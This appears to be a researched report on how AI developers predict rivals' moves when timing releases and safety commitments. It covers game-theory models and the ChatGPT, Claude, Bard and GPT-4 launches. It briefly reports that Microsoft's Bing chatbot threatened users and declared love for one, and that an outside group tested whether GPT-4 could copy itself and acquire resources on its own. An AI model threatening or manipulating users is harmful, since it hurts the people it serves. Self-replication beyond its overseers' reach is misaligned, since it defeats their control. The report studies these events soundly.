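# How AI developers anticipate rival responses when timing releases and safety commitments

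## What developers have to predict about their rivals, and how we can know what they expected

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and several Chinese companies compete with them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer can therefore lose its lead by delaying for weeks, so most of its large decisions involve guessing what its rivals will do in the meantime.

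Four of a developer's decisions matter here: when to train a model, when to let its own staff use it, when to release it, and what to promise about the other three. The training decision that matters most here is when to start pretraining, the first and largest stage, which uses very large amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved that start for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Once a model is finished, staff can begin using it well before the public hears of it.

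Developers make many of the promises in safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A framework pairs capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection, with safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model. For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. The matching safeguards include automatic filters on the model's answers, checks on which users get exemptions from the filters, and security controls. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research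 organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. The developer still writes the text and can change it. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years.

### Three predictions

A developer may need to predict when a rival will launch, how soon the rival will match a given capability, and whether the rival will copy the developer's restraint or exploit it. The developer can easily be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

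A rival's launch date is the simplest thing a developer has to predict. A company that expects a competitor to release a product on Thursday can move its own launch up to Wednesday, and by the end of the week everyone knows whether the prediction was right.

How quickly rivals will catch up takes longer to judge. Suppose a developer holds back a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. If rivals will have the same ability in three months, holding back gives defenders about three months to repair their software. The same estimate determines how much of its lead a developer would lose by pausing, since a six-week pause uses up half of a three-month lead. Outsiders have trouble checking such estimates because developers keep some of their strongest models in-house and because whether a rival has matched a capability depends on the test.

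Predictions about how rivals will respond to restraint are the hardest to check, because nobody sees the response until a developer holds back. Developers and their staff have made opposite predictions. Anthropic expects rivals to copy good safety practice under pressure from recruits, customers and the press, which it calls a "race to the top". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, describes a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies accepted that no single company could slow down alone. Anthropic now bases its safety framework partly on that more pessimistic view. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

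### When the prediction matters, and when it does not

How much a developer should care about a rival's likely response depends on the payoffs. Suppose two companies each have a powerful model ready. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to wait for more safety work or rush the model out. The numbers below are invented and represent everything the company cares about, including money and avoiding disasters.

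| Outcome, from one company's side | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 4 | 4 |
| It waits, the rival rushes | 0 | 0 |
| It rushes, the rival waits | 3 | 5 |
| Both rush | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together, a company's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to its rival waiting. Waiting is worth 4p on average, because the company gets 4 if the rival waits and nothing otherwise. Rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Waiting is better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p must exceed two thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 70% likely to wait should wait (2.8 against 2.7), but at 60% it should rush (2.4 against 2.6).

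That threshold is high. Both companies prefer joint waiting to any other outcome, yet each would still rush if it thought the other was only 50% likely to wait. Having more rivals makes waiting harder to justify. If a single company's rushing spoils the outcome for everyone who waits, a developer needs all of its rivals to wait. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to wait, the chance of that is about 66%, just under the threshold.

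If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Waiting would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Rushing is better by at least one point whatever the rival does, so a more accurate forecast of the rival's choice wouldn't change a company's decision. Both companies rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by waiting.

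Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give the general condition for waiting in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company should wait when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d, where p is the probability that its rival waits, a is the payoff for waiting together, b for waiting alone, c for rushing alone and d for rushing together. Raising p, a or b, or lowering c or d, favors waiting.

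In the stag hunt, raising p may be enough. Companies can raise it themselves by letting outsiders inspect their work, publishing test results, or announcing a delay that rivals can verify. They can also make waiting alone less damaging. If that outcome is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold for p falls from two thirds to one half.

Reassurance fails in the prisoner's dilemma because a company that feels certain its rival will wait still earns 5 by rushing and only 4 by waiting. Somebody has to change the payoffs, most obviously through regulation or legal liability. If a government fines every company that rushes an amount f, waiting is the better choice when p, the probability that the rival waits, is greater than 2 − f. A fine of 1 is therefore too small to make waiting better, a fine of 1.5 is enough if the rival is more than 50% likely to wait, and a fine of 2 is enough at any p above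 zero. The same fines would also work in the stag hunt. Askell and colleagues make the general point that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, while the reverse often fails.

Developers compete repeatedly, so rivals may retaliate next year against a company that rushes today, or wait in return if it waits. Askell and colleagues note that these prospects can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. In the two-firm model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the outcome also depends on the risk of disaster. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable when it is in between.

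Which game AI developers are playing depends on what they would do if they were sure their rivals were waiting. A signature on a petition for a joint slowdown doesn't reveal that. Axios called their position the "classic prisoner's dilemma", on the grounds that everyone may be safer slowing together while a company that slows alone risks defeat, but that description fits both columns of the table, since waiting alone scores 0 in each. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about governments racing to build AI far beyond human ability, favours the stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma", because it argues that such AI would be dangerous even to the government that won the race.

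### Promises that depend on rivals

A unilateral commitment binds a developer whatever its rivals do, while a conditional commitment applies or lapses depending on what they do. In the stag hunt, a unilateral promise to wait works well if the rival believes it. The rival's p goes to 1, and its best reply is to wait too, which gets it 4 instead of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival's best reply to the same promise is not to wait, which gets it 5 and leaves the company that made the promise with 0. A conditional promise ("we will wait as long as you do") protects against that outcome, provided each company can see in time whether the other has kept its side. That is harder to see when developers use models only in-house.

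Actual promises tend to mix unilateral and conditional commitments. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which appears unilateral. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and Williams and Freund conclude that this made all of its commitments conditional in principle.

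The current version separates the two more openly. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against weapons misuse regardless of competitors. It also promises to delay a very capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it holds a significant lead. To know whether the second promise applies, Anthropic has to predict whether rivals will soon catch up, because the policy calls for "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

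Developers also have to consider rivals when they assess marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's model adds to what rivals' models already create. If three companies already sell models that can help a criminal break into a bank's network, a fourth such model may add little risk, even though each would be dangerous on its own. This reasoning is sound if the other three models would be available anyway, but if all four companies reason this way, all four release. Anthropic's current policy requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, whenever marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

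### How to find out what a developer expected

The best evidence of what a developer expected is a dated forecast with a deadline or a probability, which anyone can score later. Developers rarely publish such forecasts about their competitors.

Policy texts come next. They carry dates, the company stands behind them, and readers can compare versions. But lawyers and communications staff shape them, and they often state a worry with no indication of how likely it is. Legal filings belong in the same class. A recent example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as making clear that Anthropic will not slow down on its own (apart from admitting outside evaluators), and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to help build better AI.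 A company has legal reasons both to be careful with such statements and to list every conceivable danger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) highlights a warning that safety measures may slow the company against competitors, which no outcome could disprove because it is worded only as a possibility.

Internal memos rank third, though one could argue for putting them higher because executives have less reason to impress regulators when they write to staff. But they often write to motivate, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat from a competitor. The public also sees only the memos that someone leaked or a court ordered released.

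Anonymous accounts in the press are weaker still, because the reader can't tell what the source saw or wanted. Later recollections are the weakest evidence. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, well after the event, that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. His account may be entirely accurate, but people who know how events turned out tend to remember having expected that outcome, so a recollection needs support from something written at the time.

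Even a well-documented prediction can mislead, for two reasons.

A developer that wants to loosen a promise has a motive to predict that its rivals will not hold back, because under a conditional commitment that prediction releases it from the promise. Williams and Freund see the same problem with marginal risk. They write that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then relied on the escape clause, it would have had "a perverse incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small". The prediction may still be true, and Williams and Freund think the competitive problem is real. But a convenient prediction deserves less weight than one that the company acted on to its own disadvantage, such as a forecast that rivals would follow its lead, backed by an actual delay.

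The other is that a prediction can cause what it predicts. In the stag hunt, both companies intend to wait when each is at p = 0.7. If one chief executive then declares that competitors will never hold back, the rival might take this as a sign that the speaker is about to rush, cut its own estimate to 0.6, and rush. Anyone scoring the forecast would mark it correct, although both companies would have waited without it. Askell and colleagues describe trust between developers as subject to vicious and virtuous cycles of this kind, and they warn that treating companies as driven only by profit "can be self-fulfilling". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that one disadvantage of racing is that it makes opponents more likely to race. Checking the order of events helps somewhat, because a rival that fixed its launch date before the prediction became public wasn't reacting to it.

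Four tests therefore apply to each case, from the ChatGPT launch of 2022 to the slowdown pledges of 2026:

1. What did the developer expect its rivals to do, in terms definite enough to turn out wrong?
2. Did it state this beforehand, and in what kind of source?
3. What did the rivals then do?
4. What did the expectation change in the developer's testing, safeguards or pace?

The fourth test is usually the hardest to apply, because it requires some idea of what the developer would have done without the prediction. A company that moves a launch forward by a day, with its safety testing already complete, has reacted to a rival without giving up any testing. If it cuts safety testing from months to weeks, it has given up a good deal, but only a plan or schedule from before the change can show that the rival was the reason. Some predictions will fail the third test because the event they concern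 never happens. If a developer never pauses because it says rivals would exploit a pause, nobody can say whether it was right.

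## ChatGPT, the unreleased Claude and Google's reply, 2022 to 2023

By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject, but none had released it to the general public. All three ran on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text. The companies knew roughly what their rivals had. In the Future of Life Institute's March 2022 interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario Amodei listed large models from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google and added, "It seems like everyone has one nowadays." They didn't know who would launch first, or whether the public would care. OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic and Google followed within four months.

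### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it then. *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, explains why. No earlier public explanation seems to exist.

Anthropic said it had held Claude back because it had decided to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". This explanation appears in a passage about research that makes models more capable, which Anthropic generally keeps private so as not to speed up the field. Anthropic was therefore worried about acceleration in March 2023, though it didn't directly give that as its reason for holding Claude back. Elsewhere in the same document, it warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. It also said it was now deploying Claude because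 the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk, so in effect it was willing to release a model once another developer had released one nearly as good.

The March 2022 interview is the best evidence of what Anthropic's leaders thought around the time of the decision. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic needed large models for its safety research but shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, explained the company's legal form with a hypothetical case in which investors wanted to sell a language model and the company chose to do more safety research first. Neither of them mentioned Claude, but they spoke eight months before ChatGPT's release, so hindsight about it can't have shaped what they said.

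Amodei said explicitly only later that he had feared starting a race. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo reported that Amodei had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that "it's not totally clear-cut". By February 2026 the race had become his main explanation. NDTV reported that he said on a podcast that "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" in the same interview, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

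These later statements fit what he said in March 2022 and may well be accurate. But the safety-research reason is better documented than the race reason, which became more prominent once the race was obvious.

### Why OpenAI launched when it did

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose gave the first detailed account of the ChatGPT launch in February 2023, in a column that Khaleej Times reprinted as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Roose reported that in mid-November 2022 OpenAI executives told staff, who had been working towards a much stronger model, GPT-4, to release a chatbot in about two weeks. Some executives worried that a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. Roose's sources were current and former employees who spoke anonymously.

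Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel identified the rival as Anthropic in The Atlantic in November 2023, citing three people who had been at OpenAI. They described rumours inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Hao told the story again in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). The most specific version comes from a Reuters investigation of June 2026, which Inside Retail republished. According to four unnamed people, OpenAI had considered launching a chat-based assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, but rumours about Anthropic's project reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in mid-November 2022, and he ordered a chatbot as fast as possible. One of the four recalled that staff suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks".

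Three sets of reporters gave much the same account over three years, which is decent evidence. But their unnamed sources may overlap, so the groups of three and four people can't be counted as seven separate witnesses. The detail about the March 2023 plan, which matters a lot for judging what the rumour changed, relies on what people recalled more than three years later.

Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 Forbes article that gives a different explanation, which doesn't involve Anthropic. Forbes reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised tools. It revived the project in November because those tools had failed to catch on inside the company, while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting great interest. Both explanations could be true, since disappointment with the tools would explain why OpenAI went back to a chatbot, and a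 rumour about a rival would explain the two-week deadline.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executive team spent a whole meeting on whether to launch ChatGPT at all, a few weeks before its release. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* quotes him as saying that "people were not 100% sure" launching was right or worth their time.

OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, its president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", and Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release" in his launch announcement. Roose's sources mentioned BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot that had flopped a few months earlier. Hao and Warzel reported that employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. After five days, Altman announced a million users,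 ten times that guess.

The hurry seems to have harmed safety less than a two-week deadline would suggest. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, and outside developers could already pay to use closely related models. Releasing GPT-4 on the same schedule would have been far riskier. OpenAI spent the following months testing GPT-4 and commissioned forecasts of how its launch would affect the race. Oversight did suffer, though. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

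### Google's alarm and the launch of Bard

Google had held back a chatbot for longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic. It announced its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but by late 2022 it had let only small numbers of outsiders try it in restricted demonstrations. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of the researchers behind LaMDA, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a release and that executives had turned them down, at least once because the program didn't meet Google's safety and fairness standards. Both men left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI.

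Google had other reasons to wait. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers would hurt the company's reputation more than a start-up's and that Google had to move more conservatively, according to CNBC. A chatbot that answers questions directly might also reduce clicks on advertisements, and Android Authority noted that Google's own chatbot could take revenue from its advertising business. Outsiders can't tell how much of Google's restraint came from safety and how much from protecting its revenue.

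ChatGPT alarmed Google almost at once. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google regarded such tools as a "code red" threat to its search engine, even as its executives stayed cautious in public. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, reassigned teams to build AI products, including some staff from Trust and Safety, the department that deals with harmful uses of Google's services. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reports that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, joined several strategy meetings in December. Kowatek's *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* adds that Google hoped to launch more than 20 products in 2023, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features.

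Nearly all of the dozens of outlets that carried this story were repeating two New York Times articles, so it counts as one newspaper's reporting. The reporting is good because the newspaper had an internal memo, an audio recording and a slide presentation, all made at the time. According to the slides, Google had set up a "Green Lane" to get quicker approval from the employees who check whether its AI is fair and ethical, and it planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing the technology. Few other documents from any of the companies connect a rival's launch so directly to looser safety review.

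Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a new version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI model built in. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance". Press reports in January had described Microsoft's plans for Bing, so Google had good reason to expect an announcement like this. Google may have chosen the 6th in order to be first, but that is only a guess from the dates.

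Before Bard opened to the public, Google advertised it with a short animation in which Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day as its shares fell by nearly 8%. Investors were also reacting to a Google presentation in Paris that day, which many found underwhelming. By mid-May the shares were higher than before the announcement.

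Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March and labelled it an experiment. The New York Times reported in April that two Google reviewers had recommended blocking the release because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to two unnamed people, Jen Gennai, who ran the review group, removed that recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former employees, reported that one tester had called Bard a "pathological liar" before its release.

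The parties agree that reviewers raised objections and that Google launched anyway, but they disagree about whether Gennai weakened the assessment. The timing is hard to explain without ChatGPT, since Google had held back similar systems for about two years and then released one less than four months after ChatGPT came out. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* concludes more cautiously that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

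### Which predictions came true

OpenAI was right that Anthropic had a capable chatbot, but probably wrong, or at least early, about an imminent launch. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, and nothing public shows that it had planned to do so in 2022. The rumour did have some basis. At the launch, Anthropic said it had spent "the past few months" testing Claude privately with companies including Notion and Quora, which suggests that it was moving towards a commercial product at about the time OpenAI became alarmed. If Anthropic had hurried, it could have launched Claude before GPT-4 came out, as some OpenAI executives reportedly feared it would.

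OpenAI therefore expected Anthropic to launch sooner than it did, and badly underestimated how popular ChatGPT would be. The second mistake mattered more, because a company that expects at most 100,000 users does not prepare for Google to reorganise itself in response.

Google's fear for its search business has proved premature at best. Its search advertising revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023 and $198 billion in 2024. But Google spent those years adding AI to its products, and without that effort the fear might have come true. Before ChatGPT, Google had behaved as if waiting would do it little harm. That looks like a mistake, but a recoverable one. Three years later OpenAI was raising the same alarm about Google, as Goldman (2025) describes in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

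Anthropic's prediction is the hardest to score because it was about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude. Based on the dates, holding Claude back delayed the race by about six months at most. Perrigo reports that Claude finished training in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release. If Anthropic could have launched soon after the spring date that it gives itself, the gap was about six months, which is also the figure Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations.

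It is doubtful that a Claude launch would have had the same effect as ChatGPT's. BlenderBot had been public since August 2022 and Character.AI's chatbots since September, and neither set off a race. Claude was a better model than BlenderBot, but Anthropic had about 50 employees and may not have been able to run a free service for millions of people.

However, rumours about Claude may have brought the race forward. If the Reuters account is right about the plan for March 2023, OpenAI launched about four months earlier than it otherwise would have. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race by three to six months compared with releasing it in 2022, but building it and keeping it in-house may have started the race four months earlier than if it had never been built. Both figures are rough, and the four-month figure depends entirely on what four anonymous people said.

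In August 2023, Amodei defended Anthropic's record on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that "we didn't cause the big acceleration" of the previous winter. He thought Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. Anthropic didn't launch the product that set off the acceleration, but his defence looks weaker if rumours about the company prompted OpenAI to hurry, a claim that was not yet public when he spoke.

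Part of the problem was that Anthropic made no public promise to keep Claude in the lab. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company holds back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. OpenAI apparently heard that Claude existed, and Anthropic's researchers had published a paper in April 2022 on how they trained a conversational assistant, so other developers could see how far they had got. If Anthropic had announced that Claude would stay unreleased for, say, a year, OpenAI might have been reassured. OpenAI might also have concluded that it had the market to itself, which is what one would expect if the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei compared the decision to a prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo.

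### Whether Anthropic should have released Claude

Given what was known in mid-2022, there was a good case for waiting. Amodei had explained in the March interview that a developer can't tell how a model will behave on a topic until somebody asks about it, and that hundreds of people might use the model before anyone does. Anthropic was a small company that had just trained the most powerful chatbot its chief executive had ever seen, so it had reason to spend some months examining it. It could always release Claude later, but it couldn't take back a launch that started a race. Google was holding back too, so general restraint among developers didn't look hopeless.

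Waiting also looked cheap in 2022. Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but nobody was forecasting billions then, and OpenAI's staff thought a chatbot might attract 100,000 people. Amodei admitted in 2023 that his record of predicting when AI would take off commercially was "terrible". The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how much Anthropic was willing to sacrifice, but it is easier to defend, because Anthropic was giving up what seemed a modest sum for some chance of a slower race and a better-understood model.

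Microsoft launched the new Bing quickly, and within days its chatbot was threatening users and declaring its love for one of them. Amodei later cited it as the best example of a company getting something very different from what it intended. More testing before release might have caught this, although OpenAI could reply that public use is also a form of testing and that it launched ChatGPT partly to collect feedback.

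The case against Anthropic's decision is mostly that the company lost influence. Reuters estimated that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. During that time, most people's idea of an AI chatbot came from ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which was less willing to delay, had the most users and attention. Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy its safety practices. Its chief executive concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this works better for the company in the lead, but adds that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Claude had come first, Anthropic could have published its safety tests alongside it and left OpenAI and Google to explain why they had published none.

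Anthropic's loss from withholding Claude is easy to overstate. Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety trusted Amodei more because he had withheld it, and by mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion. ChatGPT also drew regulators' attention to AI, which gave Amodei an audience for his warnings, including at a Senate hearing in July 2023. Launching first might not have given Anthropic a lasting lead, since OpenAI had a stronger model on the way and far more money.

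The decision seems reasonable as a way to get more safety research done, since that required only time with the model, and Anthropic got several months. It seems weak as a way to prevent a race, because that required OpenAI to hold back as well, and there is no public sign that Anthropic told OpenAI what it was doing.

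## GPT-4: forecasters asked how a launch would affect the race

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, the stronger model its staff had been working towards when they broke off to launch ChatGPT. OpenAI published a system card with it, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. In a few sentences of the card, OpenAI disclosed that it had recruited forecasters to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect competition between AI developers. Most evidence of what developers expect from their rivals comes from memos, interviews and anonymous sources, but in this case the company itself reported a formal forecast.

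### What OpenAI asked

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, "acceleration risk" means the danger that racing between developers will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. These effects can occur separately. For example, a rival could react to GPT-4 by launching earlier but testing more carefully.

OpenAI chose its forecasters by their record in forecasting competitions, so they were good at putting probabilities on events but may have known little about AI companies. A panel of AI specialists might have given OpenAI different answers about its rivals. Experts and skilled forecasters gave different forecasts about AI in a 2022 tournament described in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, where 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records, and 89 experts answered questions about risks to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI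 timelines?* gives 2060 as the superforecasters' forecast for the arrival of advanced AI and 2046 as the experts'.

The credits of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) list four employees under "acceleration forecasting": Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress.

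The forecasters predicted how changing the launch date, the publicity or the way OpenAI sold access would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. They expected that delaying GPT-4 "by a further six months" would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's in 2020.

OpenAI published no probabilities, so the predicted reduction could have been tiny or very large. It also didn't say how many forecasters there were, how much they disagreed, when it asked the forecasters, how it worded the questions or what the indicators were. It wrote that "several things" would reduce acceleration but named only two, and it reported no result for the method of selling access.

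In a separate evaluation of international stability, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would mainly affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed factors that could speed up development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and know-how that scientists share. It didn't explain how it reached these conclusions.

### What OpenAI did

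GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. It eventually used more than 50. The company wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, and that concern about acceleration was one of the reasons. (Another copy of the card gives eight months. The time from August to 14 March is about seven.)

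OpenAI claimed to have waited partly because of the race, but it didn't wait the further six months that the forecasters thought would help, and it didn't explain why. "A further six months" most naturally means waiting until about September 2023. But if OpenAI consulted the forecasters in, say, October 2022, when it might have planned an earlier launch, the March 2023 date could already include part of the delay they advised.

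The extra time could have allowed more safety testing. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources on its own. It found the early versions ineffective at this, but it didn't have access to the final version and couldn't train the model further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that the group would need to test the final version and do this extra training to reach "a reliable judgement". OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, although it had tested similar versions earlier.

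The release wasn't quiet either. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded* reported that subscribers to ChatGPT's paid version got access with a usage cap and that software developers could sign up. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* lists Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy, Duolingo and Stripe among the organisations already using the model. Guzman's *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023) called the launch the "latest salvo" in a heated competition.

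Microsoft confirmed the same day that the new Bing, presented on 7 February, had been running on a version of GPT-4. Google had therefore been responding to GPT-4 for five weeks, probably without knowing it.

OpenAI wrote that recent deployments had shown that a quiet launch has limited effect on acceleration, particularly when a product offers something new that many people can easily use. It was almost certainly referring to ChatGPT, though not by name. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest research release, but two months later it had 100 million monthly users, according to Stanford HAI. This is a fair reason to expect less from low publicity, but it isn't evidence for or against the forecast about delay.

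Restraint also can't reassure rivals who don't hear about it, a drawback of a quiet launch that the forecasters may not have considered. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that would harm the sender if it went back on them. A public promise to hold GPT-4 until September would have been one. Like an announcement that Claude would stay unreleased, the promise could have had either of two effects. Google might have taken longer over Bard, or it might have used the time to catch up.

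OpenAI probably didn't shape the forecast to suit itself, because it had nothing obvious to gain from publishing one that made its launch date look worse.

### The following twelve months

Rivals, investors and new companies all moved quickly in the year after the launch, but some of them had made their plans before it.

| Date | Event | Could the GPT-4 launch have caused it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
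| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic opens Claude to customers | No, customers had been testing it for months |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public | No, Google had announced it in February |
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind | Possibly, though ChatGPT had already alarmed Google |
| July 2023 | Elon Musk announces a new developer, xAI | Hardly, Musk had registered the company by 9 March |
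| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 for others to download and build on | Possibly |
| September and October 2023 | Amazon and Google agree to invest up to $4 billion and $2 billion in Anthropic | Possibly |
| February 2024 | Google opens Gemini Ultra, its first model at about GPT-4's level | Probably in part |
| 4 March 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus, which slightly outscores GPT-4 on several tests | Probably in part |

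Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in generative AI at about $25 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 figure. Abroad, Baidu showed its chatbot two days after GPT-4's launch, Alibaba followed in April, and three researchers founded Mistral in Paris the same month. These events fit OpenAI's expectation that demand for competing products would rise in other countries. But Baidu had already announced its chatbot in February, and the rest was predictable from the reaction to ChatGPT.

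The record on norms and safety standards is more mixed. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Two months later Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, although it had published the size of the previous model. Such secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder, but it may also slow rivals who want to copy a model. As the companies invested more and launched faster, they also wrote down new safety rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own in December.

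The race seems to have sped up over the year, as the forecasters' advice implied it would after a prompt, heavily publicized launch. This gives the advice little support, because the race was already speeding up before 14 March and would probably have continued to if OpenAI had waited.

### Why nobody can check the effect of waiting

Measuring the launch's effect would require comparing the actual year with how it would have gone if OpenAI had held GPT-4 until September. No one can observe that alternative, and what actually happened is consistent with very different accounts of it.

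Google matched GPT-4 in February 2024, eleven months after OpenAI launched it. That timing fits two accounts of what would have happened if OpenAI had waited until September 2023. If Google needed eleven months from seeing GPT-4 to match it, Google would have caught up in August 2024, and the whole race would have slowed by six months. If Google was on course to reach that level in February 2024 whatever OpenAI did, waiting would not have slowed Google and would have cut OpenAI's lead from eleven months to five.

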